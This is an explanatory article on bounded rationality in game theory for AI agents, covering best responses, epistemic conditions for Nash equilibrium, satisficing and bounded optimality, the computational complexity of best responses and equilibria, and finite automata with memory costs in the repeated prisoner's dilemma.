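# Bounded rationality in forecasting and planning by AI agents

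## What a full best response requires

Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by computation, memory, time or information. The idea comes from economics, where it contrasts with an older model of a person who knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. Artificial agents face the same limits. A chess program has limited time to choose its moves, and a bargaining program rarely has complete information about the other party.

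Anyone who deals with such an agent has to forecast what it will do and plan a good reply. The standard approach to both in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do, is to assume that every player has accurate beliefs and responds to them as well as possible. When that assumption is false, the forecast can be wrong, and the plan can fail to use an advantage or create a weakness.

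### Games, beliefs and best responses

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is either a single action or a lottery over actions, called a mixed strategy. In a longer game, a strategy has to cover every situation the player could face.

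In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies or the player's beliefs about them. A belief assigns a probability to each thing the others might do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to every belief, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A forecaster who is sure of the payoffs and of the player's competence can therefore predict defection without knowing what the player expects.

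In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the best response depends on what a player expects the opponent to do. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner scores 1, the loser scores −1, and a tie scores 0. Suppose a player expects rock with probability 1/2, and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. Paper then scores 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 on average, rock scores 0, and scissors scores −1/4, so paper is the best response to that belief.

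A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. In rock-paper-scissors, it is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Every reply then earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by changing.

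An approximate equilibrium relaxes this requirement to a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than a small stated amount by deviating. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) follows the usual practice of writing that amount as epsilon. If both players choose rock 34% of the time and each other move 33%, a player who switches to paper every time gains 0.01 a round. The size of epsilon matters because mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would count as an approximate equilibrium with an epsilon of 2, which is not small when the largest payoff is 5.

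### Three ways to miss it

To play a full best response, a player needs a correct description of the game, correct beliefs about the other players, and enough computation to find the maximum. A player can lack any one of these and still have the other two. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time, the best response is always to play paper, which earns an average of 0.25 a round when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

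One player has misread the scoring and thinks that a win with rock is worth 3. Its belief about the opponent and its arithmetic are both right, but under the misread scoring rock seems to earn 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, more than any other move. It plays rock and actually earns 0.

Another player knows the rules but wrongly thinks the opponent favours paper. It plays scissors, expecting to win 0.25 a round, but loses 0.25 a round.

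A slower player has the right rules and the right belief, but has time to evaluate only one option before it must move. It happens to evaluate rock, finds that rock earns 0, and plays it. This example is contrived because there are only three moves to compare, but in chess, players normally have to move before they can evaluate every option. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations.

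The player with the wrong rules and the player with too little time make the same move and both score zero. Someone who sees only their moves cannot tell them apart, yet forecasts for the two should differ, because more thinking time would correct only the second player's mistake.

Human experiments raise the same difficulty. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, describes studies in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Guessing X every time is right 70% of the time, but most people guess X only about as often as it appears, which lowers their accuracy to 58%. The arithmetic is trivial, so lack of computation is a poor explanation. Simon interprets the subjects as acting on a false belief that the sequence has a pattern.

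Belief and computation do overlap, though. A player that has its opponent's source code has perfect information about the opponent in one sense, but it can't use that information without running or analysing the code. Simon remarks that only an omniscient being knows the consequences of premises just by knowing the premises.

### What players must know to reach equilibrium

An equilibrium forecast requires competent players and something that makes their beliefs consistent with each other. Suppose that two people playing rock-paper-scissors know the rules, and each knows that the other maximises expected payoff given some belief. Rock makes sense for a player who expects scissors, scissors for one who expects paper, and paper for one who expects rock. Every move can be justified by some belief, so reasoning alone cannot single one out.

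*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for Nash equilibrium. In the paper, a player knows a fact when it assigns the fact probability 1. A fact is mutual knowledge when every player knows it. It is common knowledge when every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on indefinitely. A player's conjecture is its probability distribution over what the others will do.

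If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, it follows directly that their choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows that any other is rational. But this assumes that each player already has the forecast it needs of the others' choices.

For two players who are unsure of each other's actions, three things must be mutual knowledge:

- the payoffs of both players;
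- the rationality of both players;
- the conjectures of both players.

The two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, then form a Nash equilibrium. The paper calls the players Rowena and Colin. Colin knows that Rowena is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects him to do, so any action he thinks she might take must be a best response to her conjecture. The same holds for any action that Rowena thinks Colin might take, which proves the result. The proof doesn't use common knowledge, although researchers had habitually tied equilibrium to it. Aumann and Brandenburger cite more than a dozen works that do so, including some of their own.

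Under the theorem, the players' conjectures about each other form an equilibrium, but this doesn't determine their moves. If Rowena and Colin each expect the other to choose rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, each may choose any of the three. So even when the theorem's conditions hold, a forecaster learns what the players expect of each other but may still be unable to predict the next move.

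With three or more players, payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only if their information differs. All the players then agree about what each one will do, and the agreed conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

One of the paper's examples shows why the extra conditions matter. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails; she gets 1 if the coins match and he gets 1 if they differ. A third player, Matt, chooses between a bet that pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, and a sure 2. If the coins are independent and fair, the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should take the sure 2, as he does in the game's only equilibrium. But if Matt thinks the coins will match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25 and he takes it. The players can all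 be rational and agree that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and that Matt will bet. Their agreed conjectures are still not an equilibrium, because Matt expects a correlation that independent mixing rules out. Aumann and Brandenburger construct one such case with a common prior but only mutual knowledge of the conjectures, and another with common knowledge of the conjectures but no common prior. This kind of correlation could easily arise when two of the players run the same software.

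These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by chance. The demanding condition is knowing what another player expects. The paper gives the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, but it doesn't put much weight on the example. An agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent has no comparable information.

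### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

In his 1955 paper, Simon attacked the computational side of the classical model of choice. The model requires a chooser to attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know which outcomes each option leads to, or at least their probabilities. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do this in choices of any complexity.

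Simon proposed that decision makers search until they find an option that is good enough. For example, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes an offer above it. This threshold, called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In each of two chess test positions, Simon cut the lines of play he examined to fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one. He later called this behaviour satisficing.

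Simon noticed that satisficing makes an agent's choices harder to forecast. A chess player who finds a forced mate stops looking, so predicting which mate the player will choose requires knowing the order in which the player examines moves, and Simon had no theory of that order. His later essay argued more generally that, outside simple situations, predicting a boundedly rational agent requires knowing what information it has, how it represents the problem and what algorithms it can run. These are hard to find out for a person but may be documented for a program, though the program's opponent will not always have access to them.

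Computing takes time, so outside trivial environments no agent can take the best action at every instant. A chess program that searched to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore look for the best program a designer could give the agent, instead of the best action. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected value of running program *l* on machine *M* across a set of environments *E*, weighted by their probabilities. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program maximises *V* among all programs *M* can run.

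Three decision procedures from Russell and Subramanian's paper show how bounded optimality differs from satisficing and from always running the best procedure. The first takes 2 seconds and yields an action of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. Suppose the deadline is in 6 seconds. A program that always runs the highest-quality procedure doesn't finish in time. A satisficer that tries the fastest procedure first, with an aspiration level of 0.2, stops after 2 seconds. The bounded-optimal program runs the 5-second procedure and gets 0.5. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for simple machines of this type with a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

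Simon described how a limited chooser makes decisions, and the house seller in his example might have done better with the same mental abilities. Russell and Subramanian defined a standard, bounded optimality, which a program meets if no other program on the same machine can do better. They did not claim that existing agents meet it. Researchers use the terms loosely, however. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, list bounded rationality and bounded optimality as separate goals for AI, but note that some researchers class the second as a kind of the first.

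A forecaster who replaces perfect rationality with bounded optimality is still assuming that the agent does the best its hardware allows. That is true only if the developers found the best program among an enormous number of candidates, and nothing guarantees that they did.

### The case for the rational model

The rational model is a benchmark, and using it does not require believing that players are perfectly rational. Calculating that the rock players above gave up 0.25 a round, for example, requires knowing the best response. Simon granted that judging whether one decision procedure is more rational than another usually requires constructing a broader standard that both approximate. Economists have also found perfect rationality useful for forecasting and designing markets, because it lets them prove theorems about markets in equilibrium.

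A bolder defence is that players end up near a best response whether or not they work it out by reasoning. People drop moves that keep losing, firms that price badly lose money, and developers retrain or replace programs that do worse than their rivals. If this is right, the demanding conditions on what players know matter less, because they apply only when players reach equilibrium by reasoning.

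The argument works well where the same situation recurs and mistakes show up quickly. Someone who plays the prisoner's dilemma against a new stranger each time can learn to defect without any theory of what strangers think. The argument is less convincing in rock-paper-scissors, where two players who each respond to the other's last move can cycle through the three moves indefinitely. A similar problem arises with competition when a market has only a few producers, because the most profitable choice for each depends on what the others choose. Simon called this difficulty "the permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory". A forecaster facing one particular opponent has the same difficulty.

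The benchmark argument therefore holds, while the argument from learning and competition needs evidence from the game in question. A planner's payoff depends on whether it models the opponent's limits correctly. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average and always playing paper earns 0.25. But if the opponent actually plays scissors half the time, always playing paper loses 0.25. In this example, treating a limited opponent as perfect forgoes as much as the planner loses by using the wrong model of the opponent's limits.

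The work of forecasting such an agent and replying to it falls into this order:

1. Check whether the agent, or anyone, could compute a best response in the game, since for some games the problem is provably hard.
2. Choose a model of the agent's limits, such as level-k, in which players reason only a fixed number of steps about each other, or quantal response, in which they make cheap errors more often than costly ones.
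3. Test the model against what the agent does.
4. Find out whether the agent is also predicting the planner, and revise the forecast if so.
5. Choose a reply that the planner has the computation to find.
6. Measure how far the reply falls short by searching for the strategy that does best against it.

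## Checking whether a best response can be computed

A forecast that an agent will play a best response assumes that the agent can find one. A planner searching for its own best response makes the same assumption about itself. How hard the search is depends on what the agent already knows. If it knows the other player's strategy, it only has to find the response with the highest payoff. If it thinks the other player could be using any of several strategies, it has to find the response with the highest average payoff across them. If it wants an equilibrium, it has no known strategy to respond to and must find every player's strategy at once.

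Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. In a polynomial-time algorithm, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. If the number of steps doubles with each extra item, the growth is exponential, and 60 items need about 10<sup>18</sup> steps.

### A ten-round prisoner's dilemma

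Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma ten times, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in each round, and add up what they earn. Each round can end in four ways, so there are 4 possible histories before round 2, 16 before round 3 and 262,144 before round 10. Including the empty history before round 1, there are 349,525 histories in total. A player has two possible moves after each one, so each player has 2<sup>349,525</sup> strategies without randomisation, too many for any computer to compare one by one.

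But suppose the planner knows that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in round 1 and then copies the planner's previous move. Tit-for-tat is a finite automaton, a strategy run by a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It has two states, about to cooperate and about to defect. In any round, what the planner can still earn depends only on the round number and the opponent's state. Ten rounds and two states make 20 round-state pairs, one of which never occurs because tit-for-tat always starts by cooperating.

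Dynamic programming solves the last round first, then uses that answer to solve the round before it. The table shows the most the planner can earn from each round to the end of the game, depending on its next move.

| Round | Opponent about to cooperate: planner cooperates | Planner defects | Opponent about to defect: planner cooperates | Planner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | **5** | 0 | **1** |
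| 9 | **8** | 6 | **5** | 2 |
| 8 | **11** | 10 | **8** | 6 |
| 7 | **14** | 13 | **11** | 9 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 1 | **32** | 31 | **29** | 27 |

Nothing follows round 10, so the planner should defect in either state. In round 9, if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, cooperating earns 3 and keeps tit-for-tat cooperative for round 10, which is worth another 5, for a total of 8. Defecting earns 5 in round 9 but only 1 in round 10, for a total of 6, so the planner should cooperate. If tit-for-tat is about to defect in round 9, the planner should still cooperate, taking 0 in that round to earn 5 in the last. Each earlier row follows from the one above it in the same way.

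The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. Always cooperating earns 30. A planner that assumed its opponent was playing an equilibrium strategy would defect in every round, because both players would defect in round 10, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in round 9, and so on back to round 1. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14 points, 18 fewer than the best response.

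This reply is easy to find but requires more memory than tit-for-tat, which depends only on the previous round. The planner has to tell round 10 from round 9, and because every earlier round looks the same, it needs a counter or a memory of all nine earlier rounds. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017) prove in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* that some strategies based only on the previous round have no best response that uses a fixed number of past rounds, however long the finite game is. If the game never ends, a player who remembers as many rounds as its opponent can always play a best response, which it finds by identifying the cycle of moves with the highest average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation averages 3, alternating between defection and cooperation averages 2.5, and constant defection averages 1.

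Finding a best response can become harder if the planner's own memory is limited. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, describe a result that Christos Papadimitriou published in 1992 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best-response problem has an efficient solution if the planner's automaton can have at least as many states as the opponent's, but not if it is limited to fewer, because the planner then has to find the best reply among those that fit within the limit.

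### Several opponents, or one the planner is unsure about

With several opponents, the planner has to track all their states at once. Two opponents with two states each have 4 joint states, while thirty such opponents have about a billion. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) shows that finding a best-response automaton takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is "difficult" otherwise. A planner can therefore use the same backward calculation against two or three simple programs, but needs a shortcut against hundreds. For example, if the opponents all run the same program and only their combined behaviour matters, it can count how many are in each state instead of tracking each one.

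Uncertainty about a single opponent causes a similar problem. Suppose the opponent in the ten-round game either always cooperates or plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the planner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Both cooperate for as long as the planner does, so the planner can tell them apart only by defecting. Defecting from the start earns 50 against the unconditional cooperator but 14 against grim trigger. Waiting until round 10 to defect earns 32 against either. If *q* is the probability that the opponent always cooperates, defecting from the start earns 14 + 36*q* on average, which is more than waiting earns when *q* is above one half and less when *q* is below it. Starting to defect in a middle round is never better than both.

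With two candidates, the planner can do this by hand. With twenty candidates of two states each, it has to track whether each one is still possible and, if so, which state it would be in, which gives up to 3<sup>20</sup> (about 3.5 billion) combinations. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proves that finding a best response to a mixture over automata is not a polynomial problem in general, and neither is checking whether a proposed automaton is a best response. Both become polynomial if the number of automata in the mixture is known in advance, even when the planner is also unsure which game it is playing. Shortening the list of candidates can therefore make it feasible to compute an exact best response.

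A planner with no list may have to learn the opponent's strategy by playing. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes a prisoner's dilemma automaton that defects until the planner plays a particular sequence of moves, the password, and then cooperates for as long as the planner defects. A planner who knows the automaton can play the password immediately and get the highest payoff in almost every round. But an automaton with only 21 states can have a 20-move password, and if the planner doesn't know the password, then whatever order it tries sequences in, at least one possible password will still be untried after a million rounds.

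In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Passwords don't work in this game, because the opponent can't reward or punish earlier moves. A player who predicts the opponent's coin wins the same amount whether it is heads or tails. Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that learns to beat any finite automaton at this game in a polynomial number of rounds.

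### Opponents that are programs

An agent can have far too many states to list even when its code is short. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) models opponents as general-purpose programs with limited running time or memory. These are restricted versions of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and unlimited memory. The game is again a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above.

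The paper proves that, for time-limited opponents, deciding whether any reply can earn a given total is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

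The proof builds an opponent around a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables. The opponent reads the planner's first *n* moves as values for the variables, with one move standing for true and the other for false. If those values make the formula true, the opponent cooperates from then on; otherwise it defects. The opponent can check one set of values quickly, but the planner may have to try all 2<sup>*n*</sup> sets, even though it has the opponent's complete code. Once the planner finds the right moves, it can store them as a list and play them with almost no computation.

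Someone inspecting an unfamiliar program may not even be able to tell whether it will always stop and return a move, because no algorithm can decide this for every program. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by running the opponent's program with a time limit and counting a missed deadline as a defection, which is similar to how time limits work in real games.

The paper models a memory-limited opponent as a program that keeps a fixed number of bits and updates them after each of the planner's moves. Chen and colleagues say that most game-playing AI works this way. Tit-for-tat needs one bit, but a program with 40 bits can have about a trillion states. Deciding how much a reply can earn against such programs is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder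 than NP-complete ones. The best response can also need much more memory than the opponent has. Under a standard conjecture, no fixed multiple of the opponent's memory is always enough.

The difficulty of finding a best response also depends on the opponent's computing power. Chen and Tang (2015), in an earlier version with the same title, prove that if the opponent has a solver for NP-complete problems, finding a best response to it is complete for the next harder class in a standard hierarchy of complexity classes. Each further upgrade of this kind to the opponent moves the planner's problem up another level.

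Limits on computation also change which strategies are in equilibrium. In one construction, the first player opens by letting the second choose between an easy arrangement with a modest payoff and a stream of hard questions with a higher one. A wrong answer makes the first player defect permanently. A second player that can't answer the questions can't do better than the easy arrangement, so the two strategies are in equilibrium. If it gets enough computing power to answer them, it gains by switching, and the strategies are no longer in equilibrium. A forecast based on the equilibrium can therefore become wrong after an agent is upgraded, even if the payoffs stay the same.

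### Replies that no program can compute

In a game that never ends, a best response can exist that no computer could play, however much time and memory it had. Vicki Knoblauch proved this in 1994 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs averaged over all rounds. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, prove it for a large class of games in which later rounds count for less. They wanted to fix a problem with finite automata. An automaton always has a best response that another automaton can play, but finding that response may require a more powerful machine. They showed that allowing any Turing machine doesn't remove this mismatch.

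The constructions assign a number to every possible computer program. In certain rounds, the opponent treats the planner's move as an answer to the question "if program *n* runs with its own number as input, does it output 0 or something else?" The opponent runs each program for a few more steps as the game goes on, and punishes the planner if a program stops and its output contradicts an earlier answer. If the program never stops, the planner isn't punished for either answer.

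A list of safe answers exists, so a best response exists too, but no program can produce the whole list. Suppose a program *P* could. Then we could write another program, *Q*, that runs *P* on any number it receives and outputs 1 if *P* answers "0", and 0 if *P* answers "something else". *P* would then give the wrong answer about what *Q* outputs on its own number, because *Q* always outputs something different from what *P* answers.

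Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, show exactly which games have this problem when payoffs are averaged over rounds. A game has it if the planner's highest possible payoff in a round depends on the opponent's move. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 5 against cooperation and 1 against defection. An opponent can use any such gap to reward and punish the planner, which is enough to build an opponent with no computable best response. In rock-paper-scissors, the highest payoff is always 1, so a planner who knows the opponent's program can run it, see the next move and beat it.

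The opponent can be fast because it can spread its checking over many rounds. Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time strategy for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 4. An optimal reply to this strategy exists, but no program can come within less than 1 of the optimal payoff, even if early mistakes don't count.

These results matter less for actual agents than they first appear to. Real interactions end, and in a finite game against a program that always returns a move, a computer can in principle try every sequence of moves. Discounting also helps, because a planner can ignore distant rounds and lose very little. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after round 50 carries about 0.5% of the total weight. But with two possible moves per round, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> sequences of 50 moves to check. For a planner with a deadline, the practical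 obstacle is this exponential search, which is already present in finite games.

### Finding an equilibrium

A forecaster who doesn't know the players' strategies may want to compute an equilibrium. If the game has a payoff table of manageable size, it is easy to check a proposed equilibrium by testing whether any player would gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Finding an equilibrium is harder because changing one player's strategy can change what is best for the others.

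John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players can use mixed strategies. The only difficulty is finding one, which is a problem in a class called PPAD. A problem in this class is like a search through a huge network of one-way paths, where each point has at most one link in and one link out. The solver knows where one path starts. That path must stop somewhere, and the task is to find a stopping point. A short rule gives the neighbours of any point, but there can be exponentially many points, so following the path can take far too long.

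Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four or more players, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. A planner may therefore fail to find an equilibrium, and a forecast that other limited agents will play one is less reliable because they may not have found one either.

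Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps only to a limited extent. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games that computes strategies from which neither player can gain more than 0.3393 by deviating, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 5, the equivalent limit is about 1.7. Mutual cooperation, where each player could gain 2 by defecting, only narrowly exceeds that limit. Aviad Rubinstein later showed that, under a stronger assumption about PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that the possible gain is arbitrarily small.

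Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are much easier. The planner can look for the mixed strategy with the best guaranteed average, without forecasting the opponent at all. In rock-paper-scissors, let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and let *v* be the guarantee. The planner makes *v* as large as possible subject to:

- *p* − *s* ≥ *v*, in case the opponent plays rock;
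- *s* − *r* ≥ *v*, in case it plays paper;
- *r* − *p* ≥ *v*, in case it plays scissors.

The left-hand sides add up to 0, so *v* cannot be above 0, and playing each move a third of the time achieves 0. Maximising a quantity under constraints like these is called linear programming, and it takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. For a long game, however, a table of complete strategies can be too large to write down.

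Repetition can make equilibria easier to find. Burkov and Chaib-draa describe a polynomial-time algorithm by Michael Littman and Peter Stone for two-player games that repeat forever and are scored by average payoff. The players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and each threatens to hold down the other's payoff if the other deviates. Working out how to do this is a zero-sum problem, so linear programming can solve it. Christian Borgs and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium in a repeated game with three or more players is at least as hard as finding one in a one-shot game with one player fewer.

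### Worst cases and typical games

NP-completeness and PPAD-completeness are claims about the hardest cases. Typical cases may be easier, since ordinary opponents don't hide passwords or make their cooperation depend on logical formulas. Results from equilibrium solvers support this. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, can take exponentially long but usually works well. Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham also got good results from simple search methods on many kinds of test games.

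Xi Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that small random changes to the payoffs do not make two-player equilibria easy to find, unless PPAD problems are much easier than researchers believe. Later work reached a similar conclusion for larger amounts of noise. In many other problems, a little random noise does make the hard cases easy, and if that were true of finding equilibria, the PPAD results would matter little in practice. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that the hard games are not just isolated cases, but it doesn't show how common they are among the games that agents play.

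For best responses, the objection depends on who designed the opponent. The designer of a pricing program that reacts to competitors has no reason to hide how to get a good deal from it, but the designer of a program that gives better terms to anyone with the right cryptographic key does. Ordinary software checks keys all the time. A hardness proof is a good reason to check whether an opponent has this kind of hidden structure, but it is weak evidence that a particular opponent does. An algorithm with a polynomial-time guarantee is stronger evidence that a best response can be computed efficiently, because the guarantee covers every case that meets its conditions.

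### A checklist for a given game

1. List everything that the opponent's next move can depend on, count the combinations and multiply by the number of rounds. If the resulting table fits in the planner's computer, dynamic programming gives an exact best response.
2. If there are several opponents or several candidate strategies, multiply their state counts before deciding that the table fits. Merge or drop candidates that hardly affect the reply.
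3. Compare the planner's highest payoffs against each of the opponent's moves. If they are equal, predicting the next move is enough. If they differ, check whether the opponent's code makes a reward depend on a hard-to-find sequence.
4. Before using an equilibrium forecast, check whether the game is two-player and zero-sum. If it isn't, run a solver and see whether it finishes.
5. Repeat the exercise with the agent's time, memory and information instead of the planner's. If the agent could not find its best response, forecast its move with a model of its limits.

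## How the cost of memory and computation changes the game

Ordinary game theory neither limits nor charges for the memory and computation a strategy uses. A model can add a cap, which rules out strategies that need more memory or time than the agent has, or a charge, which allows every strategy but reduces its payoff according to the memory or time it uses. A program with fixed storage faces a cap, and a program whose owner pays for each second of computing faces a charge. Either way, each player chooses a machine to carry out its strategy, and a best response is the machine that earns the most against the other player's machine, after any charge.

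### A hundred-round prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each chooses a finite automaton. One of them uses grim trigger, which needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Cooperating throughout earns 300 points against it. A player who first defects in round *k*, and then keeps defecting, earns 3(*k* − 1) + 5 + (100 − *k*) = 102 + 2*k*. This is more than 300 only when *k* is 100, so the only plan that earns more than constant cooperation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302 points.

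This plan requires at least 100 states. Grim trigger cooperates in every round, so the planner's automaton always receives the same input, and its current state alone determines its next one. With fewer than 100 states, it must be in the same state in two different rounds, *i* and a later round *j*, and its states repeat in a cycle from then on. Its state in round 100 is therefore also its state in round 100 − (*j* − *i*). Because an automaton's state determines its move, it makes the same move in both rounds, but the plan is to defect only in round 100. A hundred states are enough, because the automaton can use one for each round.

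Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1995) gives the general rule that the smallest automaton for a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy can continue. Here the player may have from 0 to 99 rounds of cooperation left before it defects, so the strategy has 100 different continuations.

Defecting in the last round gains 2 points but needs 98 more states than grim trigger. It is not worthwhile if the deduction per state is more than 2/98 points, or about 0.02. The table uses a deduction of 0.03.

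| Machine | States | Points against grim trigger | Points after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 104 | 103.97 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 300 | 299.97 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 300 | 299.94 |
| Cooperate 99 times, then defect | 100 | 302 | 299.00 |

### Punishments that nobody uses

The charge deters last-round defection, but it also makes unconditional cooperation a better reply to grim trigger than grim trigger itself. Both earn 300, but unconditional cooperation needs one fewer state because it leaves out a punishment that would never be used. Once one player switches to unconditional cooperation, the other can defect in every round and earn 500 with a one-state machine. Cooperation then collapses, and two machines that always defect are in equilibrium.

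*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) analyses this problem in a game that never ends. Players care first about their average payoff and prefer a machine with fewer states only when payoffs are tied. Rubinstein also requires that neither player would want to change machines at any point during play. A pair of grim triggers fails this test, and so does a pair of tit-for-tat machines, because each pair has punishment states that are never used.

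Rubinstein proved that constant cooperation cannot be a solution. The players either defect forever or take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. In his version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. Players who swap roles every round therefore average 1 each, half of what they would get by always cooperating. Taking turns remains a solution because a machine can defect until the other player cooperates, then cooperate once and start again. If a player refuses to cooperate on its turn, the other keeps defecting, and this punishment uses no extra states.

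The result depends on when players can change machines. If they commit to one at the start, they may keep a punishment state because the machine also uses it in the opening rounds, and removing it would change the opening. If they can change machines later, they will drop the state once the opening is over. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a developer can edit the agent during the interaction.

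Rubinstein treated the cost of a state as vanishingly small, but thought a real trade-off between payoff and complexity would be more natural. In 1988 he and Dilip Abreu published a model that *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, treats as a discounted repeated game in which strategies with more states cost more. Unused states still have a cost in such a game, so a player still gains by dropping them.

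However, a player may gain little by dropping the punishment. In the 100-round example, the gain is 0.03 points out of 300, so two grim triggers are an approximate equilibrium with an epsilon of 0.03. Halpern and Pass (2014) point out in *Algorithmic Rationality* that an approximate equilibrium becomes exact if a player loses more than epsilon by switching machines. Cooperation could therefore last if a player loses more by rewriting a program than by running its unused code. Rubinstein thought unused capacities tend to disappear and compared them to social institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

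### Caps on the number of states

A cap on the number of states does not penalize unused states. If each player in the 100-round game can have at most 99 states, neither can cooperate 99 times and then defect, so two grim triggers are in equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat machines are not in equilibrium, because tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once its opponent does. A 50-state machine that defects every fiftieth round earns 301 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout. It gains 2 points in round 50, loses 3 in round 51 and gains 2 in round 100.

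Much larger caps can also support cooperation. Abraham Neyman proved the original result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both caps lie between *T*<sup>1/*k*</sup> and *T*<sup>*k*</sup>, some equilibrium has average payoffs within 1/*k* of the cooperative payoff. With *k* = 10, that is within 0.1 of 3 points a round. The theorem doesn't specify how large *T* must be, so it doesn't establish what happens in a 100-round game.

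The equilibria work by making players remember a short stretch of random moves, which uses up states they could otherwise use to count rounds. Halpern and Pass object that the strategies are too complex to explain why people cooperate. A programmer could write a machine that plays these strategies, but a forecaster would need some reason to think a programmer had done so.

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the cooperation result in 1994. In Neyman's account, their theorem allows the larger machine to be any size, but the cap on the smaller machine's size must grow without limit as the game gets longer, and more slowly than exponentially in the number of rounds. For games with rational-number payoffs, the theorem covers any outcome that gives each player more than the other player could hold them down to.

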